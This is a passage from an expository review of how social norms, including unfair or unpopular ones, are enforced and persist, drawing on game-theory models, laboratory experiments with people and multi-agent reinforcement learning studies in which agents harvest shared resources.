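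In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) avoid this regress with a rule that requires people to follow the norm and to punish anyone who breaks it or fails to punish when they should. Once nearly everyone acts on this rule, almost any behaviour can be stable, including behaviour that harms the whole group.

A simplified version of the condition needs three quantities. Let c be the cost of complying, p the total penalty that a lone offender receives from the rest of the group, and k the cost to one member of punishing one offender. The norm is stable if

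p > c and p > k

The first inequality makes breaking the norm worse than following it, and the second makes sparing an offender worse than punishing one. Neither includes the norm's benefit to the group. If members often make mistakes, the burden of punishing them grows. With m offenders to punish per round, an agent that stops both complying and punishing saves c + mk, so p must be larger than c + mk.

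Suppose that a norm requires each of ten agents to destroy 6 of its points every round (c = 6). The other nine agents each fine an offender 1 point (p = 9), and each gives up half a point to do so (k = 0.5). An agent that stops destroying its points saves 6 and loses 9. An agent that keeps destroying its points but doesn't fine an offender saves half a point and also loses 9. All ten therefore keep destroying 6 points per round, although they would all gain by stopping together.

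The same numbers can support an exploitative norm. If six of the agents each pay 6 points per round to the other four, who receive 9 each, a payer who refuses alone still loses 9 in fines. The recipients impose only 4 of those points, too few to deter a refusal that saves 6. The other 5 come from fellow payers, who would be fined themselves if they didn't fine the refuser. If all six stopped paying and punishing at once, each would lose 4 per round to the recipients' fines instead of 6 in payments.

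This condition applies to a group that already punishes, and does little to explain how punishment starts. A single punisher among nine offenders would spend 4.5 points per round fining them 1 point each, without changing anyone's behaviour. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) addresses this problem with a model in which punishers signal their intentions first. They cooperate and punish only if enough others in the group have signalled too, so a lone punisher doesn't punish in vain.

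### Axelrod's metanorms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated the punishment of non-punishers in 1986, in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. He used the term metanorm for a norm of enforcing another norm. In his game, 20 agents repeatedly get the chance to cheat. A cheat gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. An agent that notices can punish, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. Each agent's boldness determines how much risk of detection it accepts, and its vengefulness is its probability of punishing. High scorers leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, and mutation occasionally changes a trait at random.

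When agents could punish only cheating, vengefulness tended to decline because punishers lost points, and cheating then spread. Axelrod next let agents also punish anyone who had noticed a cheat and done nothing. As before, the punished agent lost 9 points and the punisher lost 2. An agent who ignored a cheat now avoided losing 2 points but risked losing 9, and a norm against cheating formed in all five runs.

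The result was fragile. Galán and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and could get the opposite outcome by running it longer, slightly changing some parameters, or changing arbitrary assumptions. A mathematical analysis, *Axelrod's metanorms models*, helps explain why the length of a run matters. With mutation, the population's long-run behaviour does not depend on where it started, so a norm that forms early may be a poor guide to how the population will spend most of its time. Without mutation, a population whose members all follow the same strategy would keep that strategy forever, whatever it was.

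Another replication, *The evolution of metanorms*, generally supported Axelrod. He had speculated that the norm needed a link between an agent's readiness to punish cheats and its readiness to punish non-punishers, but in this replication it did not. The results were more complicated with two groups that differed in power and interests. Together, these studies suggest that metanorms can support a norm, but not reliably.

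### Enforcing a norm in order to look sincere

In these models, agents punish because they would otherwise face punishment themselves. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, propose a different motive. People who believe in a norm often despise those who follow it just to fit in, so someone who complies without believing may worry about being found out. Criticising people who break the norm, which the paper calls false enforcement in such cases, is an easy way to look sincere. A student who secretly dislikes heavy drinking might mock a classmate who stays sober, which adds to the pressure that made the first student drink.

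They simulated 1,000 agents on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five agents believed in the norm and always complied. The other 995 privately opposed it, with convictions S spread evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbours enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing deviance. An agent that opposes the norm follows two rules:

- it complies if pressure > S
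- it also enforces the norm if pressure > S + K, where K = 0.125 is the added cost of enforcing

If three of an agent's eight neighbours enforce the norm and none oppose it, the pressure is 0.375. Under that pressure, nearly all disbelievers would comply, and the two-thirds of them with convictions below 0.25 would also start enforcing the norm. Believers enforce only while more than one-eighth of their neighbours deviate, so they stop once the disbelievers around them comply.

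The norm did not spread when the five believers were scattered at random. But when they were neighbours, they could get the agents around them to enforce it, and enforcement could then pass from neighbour to neighbour until almost everyone was enforcing a norm that 99.5% of the population disliked. The norm would then have lasted even if the believers had left. Adding an equal number of opponents with unshakeable convictions did not stop the spread. In a version where agents decided with some randomness, cascades could start without any believers.

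The cascade depends on local contact. If every agent can see the whole population, five believers produce a pressure of about 0.005, while even the most weak-willed disbeliever needs more than 0.125 to start enforcing. Believers must then make up about a third of the population to set off a cascade. Neighbourhoods must also overlap. On the grid, two non-adjacent agents can share three neighbours, which is enough to carry enforcement from one neighbourhood to the next. When Centola and colleagues replaced more than about 10% of the ties with random long-distance ones, this overlap shrank and cascades never occurred. They describe the whole effect as a sampling problem, in which people mistake the pressure around them for the opinion of the population.

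Such a norm can collapse when its enforcers come to believe in it. In one experiment, agents who had enforced the norm for long enough became believers. They no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped enforcing, and the pressure on the remaining disbelievers fell. In a representative run, everyone except the original believers was enforcing the norm by time step 80. The norm collapsed at around step 560, and 40 steps later two-thirds of the population refused to comply.

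The model includes people's convictions but not their material payoffs. It therefore explains unpopular norms, which include exploitative norms only if the people who lose from them also dislike them. Centola and colleagues knew of no empirical study that clearly favoured their mechanism over the alternatives. One alternative is that people merely imagine that others would punish them, in which case a single open dissenter could end the norm. Experimenters have since tested false enforcement in people.

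### Norms as signals that assign roles

A norm can also last because it assigns each agent a role. Drivers obey a traffic light largely because they expect the drivers on the other road to obey it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced. Each player receives a signal that suggests an action, and none can gain by ignoring its signal while the others follow theirs. The economist Herbert Gintis later proposed that social norms work this way, as a kind of choreography.

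In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) builds on a model by Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay to analyse which of these norms spread. His main example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach a crossing. The table gives a driver's payoff in one version of the game.

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 3 | 1 |
| **Go** | 3.5 | 0 |

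Suppose a light always shows green to one driver and red to the other. The driver with the red light gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going, and the driver with the green light gets 3.5 by going and 3 by stopping, so both do best by obeying the light.

The light can raise the average payoff by sometimes showing red to both drivers, since two waiting drivers get 6 between them instead of 4.5. If it does so too often, however, a driver who sees red will gamble that the other driver is waiting too. Let b be the probability of a double red and L the extra payoff from going when the other driver stops. If the light never shows green to both, Puelma Touzel finds that obeying it is rational as long as

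b < 1/(1 + 2L)

Here L is 0.5, so b must stay below 0.5. Near that limit, drivers average about 2.6 points. Without a signal, they would average 2.3 in the equilibrium where each chooses at random. A stronger temptation to go lowers the limit, so less mutual restraint is possible.

Puelma Touzel then let norms spread by the replicator dynamics, the imitation rule that Bruner applied to bargaining. A norm of always going never lasted. When double reds were common, the vast majority of starting mixtures led to obeying the light. When double reds were rare, many starting mixtures also led to a stable norm of doing the opposite of what the light indicated, because a light that nearly always shows one driver red and the other green works almost as well when everyone reads it backwards.

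The signals in this analysis favour neither player, but each driver would still do best to obey if the signal were a label, with dark drivers always going and light drivers always stopping. Dark drivers would then get 3.5 per encounter and light drivers 1, whereas a traffic light that favoured each equally often would give everyone an average of 2.25. The total payoff and the incentives to obey are the same in both cases, so the equilibrium itself does not favour the fair signal over the exploitative one.

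### How attitudes to risk can lock in zero-sum norms

The models so far take the game as given, but people can also differ over what kind of game they are playing. Employees may treat promotion as a contest that one person wins at another's expense, or see their careers as growing with the team's success. *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (Mengesha, Sun and Roy, 2026) defines a norm as the type of game that comes to dominate a population. In its model, agents judge payoffs subjectively and choose between two actions with varying precision. The population then shifts towards the types of game whose players earn more against the mixture of other types.

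Agents with no aversion to risk or loss settled on coordination games, in which both players gain by matching each other. Risk-averse agents settled on games in which each player does best to defect whatever the other does. One of these was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players would get more if they cooperated. When Mengesha and colleagues added loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, the population returned to coordination games. The two biases have opposite effects, so the model's prediction for real people depends on the strength of each.

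A population can get stuck in a defecting norm because someone who starts cooperating alone loses to the majority. Mengesha and colleagues infer that campaigns to persuade people that cooperation benefits them would fail as long as the risks people face stay the same. Insurance or a safety net might work better, because it would change which norm the population drifts towards. They leave testing these predictions to future work.

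In simulations with 200 agents, settings with higher total welfare also tended to have more inequality, because agents who chose more precisely gained at the expense of those who chose less precisely. More equal settings had lower welfare because everyone's choices were closer to random. Some settings combined high welfare with zero-sum norms, so these norms did not always make the population poorer. The agents interacted only in pairs, so the simulations leave out any wider damage from low trust.

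### Why a lasting norm may still be a bad one

In the enforcement models, a norm lasts because people lose by deviating from it, and they can lose just as much by deviating from a harmful norm. This undermines the idea that a norm's survival is evidence in its favour, which would follow if norms generally lasted because they were useful. Social scientists have often explained norms by their usefulness. Centola and colleagues, for example, quote the economist Kenneth Arrow, who saw norms as society's way of compensating for market failures. *Interaction between games give rise to the evolution of moral norms* presents a model in which harmful norms are even as likely to evolve as beneficial ones, because a norm's evolution depends on what the individual loses by it, not on what the group gains.

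Sanctions can likewise support either fair or exploitative norms. In experiments where people contribute to a common fund, punishment often raises contributions, but *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* notes that people in some cultures also punish violations of norms of sexual purity. In the simulations behind *Dynamics and Stability of Collective Action Norms*, even rewards for working towards a collective good could lead group members to enforce norms that opposed it. Artificial agents can also learn to enforce pointless rules. Letting agents sanction each other may therefore entrench whatever norm they already have, so its effect on fairness depends on that norm.

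Free exit would limit the harm a norm can do. If the ten agents who destroy 6 points per round could leave freely, they would, and they could no longer be fined. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, doubts that free exit protected people for most of human history. Hunter-gatherers had few chances to join another band, and often took a threat of expulsion as a threat of death.

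### Where the punishers' power comes from

Cofnas mainly criticizes models of cultural evolution for treating punishment as something individuals do to one another on equal terms. In real societies, people with little power usually cannot punish those with more. People also decide together whom to punish, after gossip and argument about whether the punishment is legitimate. He finds even the signalling model of Boyd and colleagues too individualistic, because its punishers count how many others are willing to act but never agree on a plan.

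Cofnas, drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, argues that majority coalitions controlled early human bands and deliberately shaped moral norms for the common good. If so, norms that harmed nearly everyone should have been easier to remove than the models imply. A norm that served the majority at a minority's expense would not have faced the same opposition.

Unequal power would also change the earlier example of six payers and four recipients. There, every agent could fine every other agent 1 point, and the payers could free themselves by refusing together. If instead each recipient can take 2 points from anyone who refuses, and the payers cannot fine anyone, refusing costs 8 points even when all six refuse together, so paying 6 is still better. The payers are then ruled by force, although an observer would see the same payments in both cases. The condition p > c also holds in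 both cases, but it takes p as given, so it cannot show whether the payers could end the arrangement by acting together.

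## Tests with people: do unequal norms form as the models say?

Several research teams have tested the bargaining and enforcement models on people, mostly students or online workers playing for small sums. The results tend to go in the direction the models predict, but real groups behave much less uniformly than simulated ones.

### A laboratory test of the Red King effect

In the Red King models, a minority tends to settle for less because its members meet the other group more often and adapt sooner. Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin tested this prediction with 112 people in 14 sessions (*On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, 2019). Each session lasted 100 rounds, with six people in the majority and two in the minority. People played only against members of the other group, so minority members played every round while majority members played about 33 rounds each.

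The players divided ten points and could ask for only 4 or 6. If both asked for 6, both got nothing. Mohseni and colleagues left out the option of 5 because people in laboratories strongly favour equal splits. They also didn't tell the players about the groups, which ruled out prejudice and group loyalty as explanations. Each player received $7 plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly chosen rounds.

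In the first 20 rounds, both groups asked for 4 about equally often. In the last 20, minority members asked for 4 in 69% of encounters and majority members in 50%. At those average rates, a minority member can expect about 3.7 points per encounter and a majority member about 4.1, compared with 4 and 6 under a complete convention.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but a study of this size would miss an effect this large 42% of the time. Mohseni and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive rather than conclusive. The minority asked for 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and in one session the majority asked for 4 much more often than the minority. Some variation between sessions fits the theory, since the majority came out ahead in only 65% of the researchers' simulations with the same group sizes. Only one session came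 close to a complete convention, with the minority always asking for 4 and the majority asking for 6 in 92% of encounters.

Majority members often failed to exploit a cautious minority. In one session, they asked for 4 in 44% of encounters, even though the minority did so in 90%. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these players disliked either risk or getting more than their partners. The experiment can't show whether a minority would still lose out if people could ask for 5. Majority members also had so few encounters that the gap might have grown or shrunk with longer play.

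### Enforcing a judgement one does not hold

In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested the false-enforcement model's assumption that people sometimes punish dissent to look sincere. They ran three experiments with students, in which the "norm" was a shared verdict on a wine or a text, not a rule about sharing resources.

In the first experiment, 52 students tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Two cups held the same wine, and the third held that wine with added vinegar. Before grading them, each student saw the grades of four other tasters, whom the researchers had simulated. These tasters praised one of the identical cups and mostly graded the other below even the vinegary one. After the student responded, a fifth simulated taster gave the identical cups equal grades. Just over half of the students followed the majority to some extent, grading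 one identical cup below the other.

The students then graded each other's skill as tasters. Half expected the group to see their grades, and the other half graded anonymously. Among the students who had gone along with the majority, those grading in public favoured the majority over the dissenter, while those grading anonymously favoured the dissenter. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

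The second experiment had a similar result with a different task. Seventy-six students read a passage that the physicist Alan Sokal had written to be unintelligible. The researchers attributed it to a fictitious Harvard professor. Students who graded it privately gave it 1.6 on average, where an A is 4, while those who had seen four favourable grades gave it 2.7. Students who had praised the text rated its lone critic about as highly as its admirers when their ratings were anonymous, but lower when their ratings were public.

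False enforcement also seems to signal sincerity. In the third experiment, 45 students guessed the private opinion of a participant in an earlier study who had publicly praised the same text. They guessed a private rating of 7.7 out of 10 if that person had also marked down a critic of the text, and 6.3 if not.

These experiments support the model's assumption about individual behaviour, but they don't test whether false enforcement spreads through a population, because the other group members were simulated. The students also gave up nothing by enforcing the norm, and Willer and colleagues expect less enforcement when people have to give something up. False enforcement may also require some uncertainty, since students in a pilot study did not go along with a majority that preferred the vinegary wine to an untainted one. People who lose money under an exploitative norm may be surer of their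 loss than these students were about wine, so the findings may not extend to them.

### When the losers deviate on purpose

In the model of Axtell and colleagues, low-group agents ask for an equal share only by mistake. The economists Samuel Bowles and Suresh Naidu argue that people usually reject unequal terms on purpose. Their *Evolutionary Dynamics of Class Structures* (2005) models a rich and a poor class whose members meet in pairs. Each person proposes either an equal or an unequal contract, and both get nothing if their proposals differ. People occasionally and independently reject the current contract, but only when they would gain if enough others did the same.

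Suppose the equal contract gives each side 50 and the unequal one gives the rich 70 and the poor 30. If a fraction x of poor people insist on the equal contract, a rich person expects 50x from proposing it and 70(1 − x) from proposing the unequal one. Rich people therefore switch to the equal contract once x exceeds 58%. By the same reasoning, poor people give up the equal contract once more than 62.5% of the rich insist on the unequal one.

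When errors are random, people also deviate against their own interests, so fewer deviations are needed to change the contract. Poor people will switch to the equal contract if just over 37.5% of the rich propose it by mistake, and rich people will switch to the unequal one if about 42% of the poor propose it by mistake. The table shows the smallest number of deviations that can change the contract.

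| Poor and rich | Deviations | To end the unequal contract | To end the equal contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | Deliberate | 30 poor | 32 rich |
| 50 and 50 | Random | 19 rich | 21 poor |
| 80 and 20 | Deliberate | 47 poor | 13 rich |
| 80 and 20 | Random | 8 rich | 13 rich |

If both classes deviate equally often, the contract that takes more deviations to end prevails in the long run. When the classes are the same size, random errors and deliberate deviation both favour the equal contract. When the poor outnumber the rich by four to one, random errors still favour the equal contract, but deliberate deviation favours the unequal one.

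Being more numerous puts the poor at a disadvantage here because a large share of a big group rarely protests at once by chance. If each poor person independently rejects the contract 20% of the time, at least 58% of a group of five will reject it in about 6% of periods. For a group of ten, this happens in only about 0.6% of periods. The disadvantage reverses if the poor can coordinate, because they no longer depend on chance.

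*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) shows that an unequal convention can last even if it produces less in total than the alternative. Such a convention can also last when poor people deal mainly with others nearby while the elite has wider connections. According to Bowles and Naidu, barriers to upward mobility also help unequal contracts survive because they keep the elite small.

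Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that people tend to deviate toward the option they prefer. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in an earlier draft of the paper, cite a coordination experiment by Lim and Neary. Participants departed from their best reply about 2% of the time when it was also their preferred option, and about 21% of the time when it was not.

In *Does increasing inequality threaten social stability?*, Barr, Hochleitner and Sonderegger (2024) tested more directly who breaks an unequal convention. People from two groups met in random pairs over 100 periods and earned money only if they chose different actions, one of which paid more. In the first 50 periods, the groups settled on different actions, so one group earned more than the other. The researchers then changed the pay gap. A wider gap destabilised the convention, and members of the low-paid group broke it first.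 Sudden increases were more destabilising than gradual ones, and the effect was stronger when the low-paid group's own earnings also fell.

Self-interest alone would not produce this breakdown, since a low-paid member who switches alone earns nothing. Barr and colleagues explain the result with a dislike of being worse off than others. They write the value of the low-paying action as

l − θ(h − l)

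where l and h are the low and high payoffs and θ is the strength of that dislike. For a person with θ = 0.5, payoffs of 2 and 4 give a value of 1, so the person keeps to the convention. If the high payoff rises to 8, the value falls to −1, and the person would rather both players got nothing. A person with θ = 0 would accept the low payoff however much the other group earned.

### Why some unequal arrangements fell

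Bowles and Naidu apply their account to the labour market of apartheid South Africa. White employers offered black workers only menial jobs at low wages, and black workers did not demand skilled ones. Bowles and Naidu regard each side's behaviour as a best reply to the other's. Real wages for black gold miners did not rise between 1910 and 1970, although productivity increased many times over. Strikes began to spread in the early 1970s and multiplied after the mid-1980s. Many employers then raised wages and promoted black workers, before the government lifted its ban on the African National Congress in 1990.

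The case fits the model only in part. By Bowles and Naidu's figures, black workers who rejected the old terms made up at most 11% of the non-agricultural labour force, even at the peak of the strikes. In the model, more than half of the poor must deviate for the norm to change, whatever the payoffs. But a strike can shut down a whole mine, whereas a refusal in the model stops only one deal with one employer. Law and police violence also upheld apartheid, so it was partly rule by force.

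Historians and economists also disagree about what caused the change. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson attribute it to negotiations between political leaders from 1990. Bowles and Naidu (2008), in *Persistent Institutions*, reply that economic practice had already changed by then and helped bring about the political transition. They accept that rulers ended other institutions, as when Tsar Alexander II freed Russia's serfs after bargaining within the elite. English serfdom, by contrast, declined in the decades around 1400 as more and more peasants refused its terms.

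Bowles and Naidu suggest that early capitalism made such challenges easier because information spread more readily among workers and incomes became more polarised. This could explain why older class systems lasted for centuries while industrial ones soon met resistance. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the researchers didn't draw them from a systematic sample of unequal institutions.

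### What people choose without knowing their place

People in an unequal arrangement know whether they gain or lose by it. The philosopher John Rawls argued that a fair way to choose principles for a society is without knowing one's own position in it, behind a "veil of ignorance". He predicted that people would then give priority to the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return.

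*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different density. An AI assistant could either help the most disadvantaged members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the densest fields. Some participants chose the assistant's principle before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards. The other three group members were bots, but only participants in the fourth study knew this.

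*How can we build human values into AI?* (Gabriel and McKee, 2023), a summary of the research, reports that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their position. The second figure is less certain because the description of the same chart also puts it at about half the first. Weidinger and colleagues report that the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 9.3 in the first study, and by 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three.

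The fifth study replaced the written descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only bar charts of the outcomes, and found no significant effect. Gabriel and McKee nevertheless describe the pattern as consistent across all five studies. The wording of the options seems to matter, perhaps because it prompts people to think about fairness.

Choices made behind the veil were also more stable. After the harvest, participants imagined another round in a new, randomly chosen field. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off, and had benefited, now imagined a position in which this principle would disadvantage them. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

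Participants' explanations suggest that fairness, and not only the fear of getting a bad field, influenced their choices behind the veil. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for 51% of the variation in those choices, and their attitude to risk for 6.5%. However, they had only two principles to choose from. In earlier experiments, Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for a compromise that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total.

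### What carries over to artificial agents

The Red King experiment is relevant to artificial agents because the mechanism Mohseni and colleagues propose assumes only that people respond to incentives and learn from repeated encounters, and reinforcement learners do both.

The effects of fairness norms do not apply to artificial agents in the same way. People bring these norms into the laboratory, while a simulated agent has them only if its designers build them in or its training supplies them. A self-interested agent in the majority would ask for 6 once that earned it more, and one in Barr and colleagues' low-paid group would behave like the person with θ = 0. Experiments with people may therefore understate how unequal the norms of artificial agents can become and how long those norms can last.

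A veil of ignorance would not make a self-interested agent fair either. An agent with an equal chance of occupying each of four positions has an expected reward of a quarter of the group's total, so it would choose the principle with the highest total, as Harsanyi predicted, unless its designers had made it averse to risk.

Artificial agents may also lack the deliberate resistance that Bowles and Naidu describe. A simple reinforcement learner departs from its usual behaviour because it explores at random, as the cars at the crossroads did, not because its group would gain from a change. The random-error models describe such agents better, but only while the agents keep exploring. After that, they no longer make the accidental deviations that could end an unequal norm.

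## Reinforcement learners that pursue only their own reward

In 2017, researchers at the AI company DeepMind began putting self-interested reinforcement learners into small video-game worlds to see how they would treat one another. The agents can only move, turn and fire a beam. They have no action called "cooperate" or "defect", and they learn by trial and error how to use their actions to earn reward.

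### Scarcity and aggression

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, built a game called Gathering, in which two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow back after a set delay. Each agent can fire a beam at the other, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Hits do not directly change either agent's score, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

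After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often if apples were scarce or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. When apples grew back faster than one agent could eat them, removing the rival brought no benefit, and the agents left each other alone.

To find out what kind of game this was, Leibo and colleagues made agents trained in peaceful conditions play against agents trained in aggressive ones. Let R be an agent's average score when both are peaceful and P its score when both are aggressive. T is what an aggressive agent gets against a peaceful one, and S is what the peaceful one gets. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

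R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S

The first three conditions make mutual peace better than mutual aggression, better than being exploited, and better on average than exploiting and being exploited equally often. The last gives agents a motive for aggression, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. Most versions of Gathering that met the definition involved both motives, which makes them Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns having the apples to themselves, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets a turn.

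Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves get more reward when they catch their prey together. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in this game, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore helped agents do whatever brought more reward, and had no consistent effect on cooperation.

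### How a shared orchard collapses and recovers

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Leibo and colleagues gave 12 agents an orchard to share. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing an apple if more than four apples are nearby, 5% if there are three or four, and 1% if there are one or two. If there are none, nothing grows there until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An empty spot therefore takes about 10 steps to regrow an apple in a full patch and about 100 in a thin one.

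Suppose that eating one apple now prevents six others from growing later. An agent alone in the orchard would lose six apples to gain one. But if 12 agents share the harvest equally, each agent's share of those six is only half an apple, so an agent gains more by eating the one apple now. Consistent with this reasoning, a single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but the group of 12 did not.

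At first, the agents wandered at random and collected plenty of apples. They learned to head for the densest patches and stopped using their beams, which brought them nothing. After about 900 rounds, they had become so good at harvesting that they began to strip the orchard. At the worst point, it was bare about halfway through each round, and the agents collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

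From about round 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually rose slightly above its starting level. The agents had learned to hit rivals with the beam, which removes them for 25 steps, rather than to harvest with restraint. They first did this when apples were scarce, because it benefited them, and gradually extended it to times of plenty. So many agents were out of the game at any one time that the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents went on depleting the orchard.

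After 3,000 rounds, an agent earned more by fighting with its beam than by staying peaceful, however many others fought. Universal fighting was therefore an equilibrium, although the average return would have been highest with five agents fighting and seven staying peaceful. Returns would have been unequal even then, because fighters always earned more than peaceful agents.

### Inequality from exclusion

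In another experiment, only one of the 12 agents could use a beam to remove others. It drove the other 11 out of a small territory and harvested sustainably inside it. They stripped the rest of the map and earned less. This is closer to rule by force than to an exploitative norm, because the 11 stayed away to avoid being removed and could not remove the armed agent in return.

Inequality also arose among agents with equal powers. Perolat and colleagues gave all 12 agents a beam and divided the map into four walled regions. When each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to guard one took most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but never did if one region had denser and faster-growing apples. With extra entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

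A chance difference in timing could therefore have lasting effects, but only where the map made it easy to exclude others and one territory was better than the rest. The patches that others were kept out of were also the best maintained, so exclusion would look like a success if judged by sustainability alone. Perolat and colleagues point out that territories have also emerged in real fisheries and in laboratory experiments where people harvested a similar shared resource.

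Researchers still use such games, as in the evaluation suite *SocialJax* (2025), but they have become less hopeful about what independent learners can achieve. Perolat and colleagues suggested that trial and error might sometimes be enough to manage a shared resource. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) wrote in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* that learners sharing no information usually cannot resolve social dilemmas unless the environment happens to help them. Much of the later work therefore either changes the agents' objectives to include one another's rewards or gives the agents more information to learn from, such as a record of who has punished whom.

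### How a pointless rule can help

Agents must learn to punish the right targets before punishment can support a norm. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how they learn this. Eight agents eat berries worth 4 points each, which are so plentiful that nobody competes for them. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after eating one, an agent starts to get only 1 point for each further berry, and the delay makes it hard to learn which berry caused the drop.

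In one version of the game, pink berries are taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour, but only the others can see the change. Any agent can hit another with a punishing beam that takes 35 points from the target. The punisher loses 20 points for hitting an unmarked agent but gains 15 for hitting a marked one. Enforcing the taboo thus benefits the punisher, although each punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points. Agents learned to avoid the poison better with this taboo than without it, because the punishment came soon after the offence. Their overall welfare rose despite the punishments.

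Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents learned to enforce and obey the rules faster, and welfare rose further. This happened because spotting and hitting a marked agent is the same skill whichever rule it has broken, while each forbidden berry takes separate practice to avoid. The second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise punishing. Once they punished reliably, other agents learned sooner which berries to avoid.

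The design leaves out the problem of second-order free riders because the game rewards agents for enforcing rules. The researchers also chose the taboos, so the result does not show which rules a group would develop on its own. The benefit came from practice in enforcement, which harmful rules can also provide. A ban on a food that only some agents needed would presumably provide the same practice but harm those agents.

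### Learning norms from public punishment

Vinitsky and colleagues also let the content of the norm emerge. In one of their two games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so the group eats more if every agent plants the same colour. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each agent does better if the others do the planting.

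Agents can zap one another, and every agent receives a record of all the zaps and of all the occasions when an agent could have zapped another but did not. Each trains a classifier on this record to estimate the probability Ψ that the group would punish what another agent has been doing. Its own reward then gets an extra term:

- +α if it punishes when Ψ is at least 0.5
- −β if it punishes when Ψ is below 0.5

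In the main experiments, β was twice α. With this self-directed sanction, the agents no longer learn from the environment's reward alone, but the sanction does not depend on how well other agents do.

Groups with the classifier were more likely than ordinary learners to settle on one colour, and they earned a higher total return. They zapped about as often as ordinary learners, so the gain came from a change in which behaviour they punished. If agents by chance zap planters of one colour slightly more often early on, the classifiers learn the pattern, and the whole group starts punishing that colour. Some groups settled on blue in this way, although every agent would have done at least as well under red or green.

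Suppose, for simplicity, that one colour fills the field and each agent eats 100 berries, worth 2 points each in its favourite colour and 1 point otherwise. Agents that favour that colour earn 200 points each and the others earn 100, a difference that the group's total does not show.

| Colour of the field | Each agent that prefers red | Each agent that prefers green | Sum for all 16 | Gini index |
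|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 100 | 2,400 | 0.17 |
| Green | 100 | 200 | 2,400 | 0.17 |
| Blue | 100 | 100 | 1,600 | 0 |

The red and green norms have the same structure as the two-player matching game, and alternating between them each round would give everyone an average of 150. The collective return that Vinitsky and colleagues report would be the same under the red norm, the green norm or alternation. They acknowledge that in some games their design might produce only harmful or "deeply unfair" norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, which also have such norms.

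### Inferring rules by watching

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) uses no punishment. Its agents plan with a model of the environment instead of learning habits from reward. Four of them share an orchard beside a river, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a farmer, a cleaner or an "egalitarian". Three experienced agents follow five rules. For example, nobody may take apples from another's territory, cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, and farmers must pay cleaners in apples. The fourth is a newcomer that knows none of the rules.

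The newcomer assumes that the others share some set of rules and otherwise pursue their own reward. It has a list of 68 possible rules and starts by giving each a probability of 5%. Whenever another agent acts, the newcomer works out how likely that action would be with and without a given rule. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the action with the rule / probability without it)

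An agent that walks past apples on someone else's land gives up an easy reward, which is evidence of a rule against taking them. The newcomer obeys a rule once its probability reaches 95%. Raising the probability from 5% to 95% changes the odds from 1:19 to 19:1, so the evidence must favour the rule by a factor of 361. If each observation is twice as likely with the rule as without it, nine observations are enough.

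The newcomer then complies because its designers have given it a motive. It loses 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a ban and gains 1 point for fulfilling a duty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that designers can often build this motive into machines, which then have to learn only the content of the rules.

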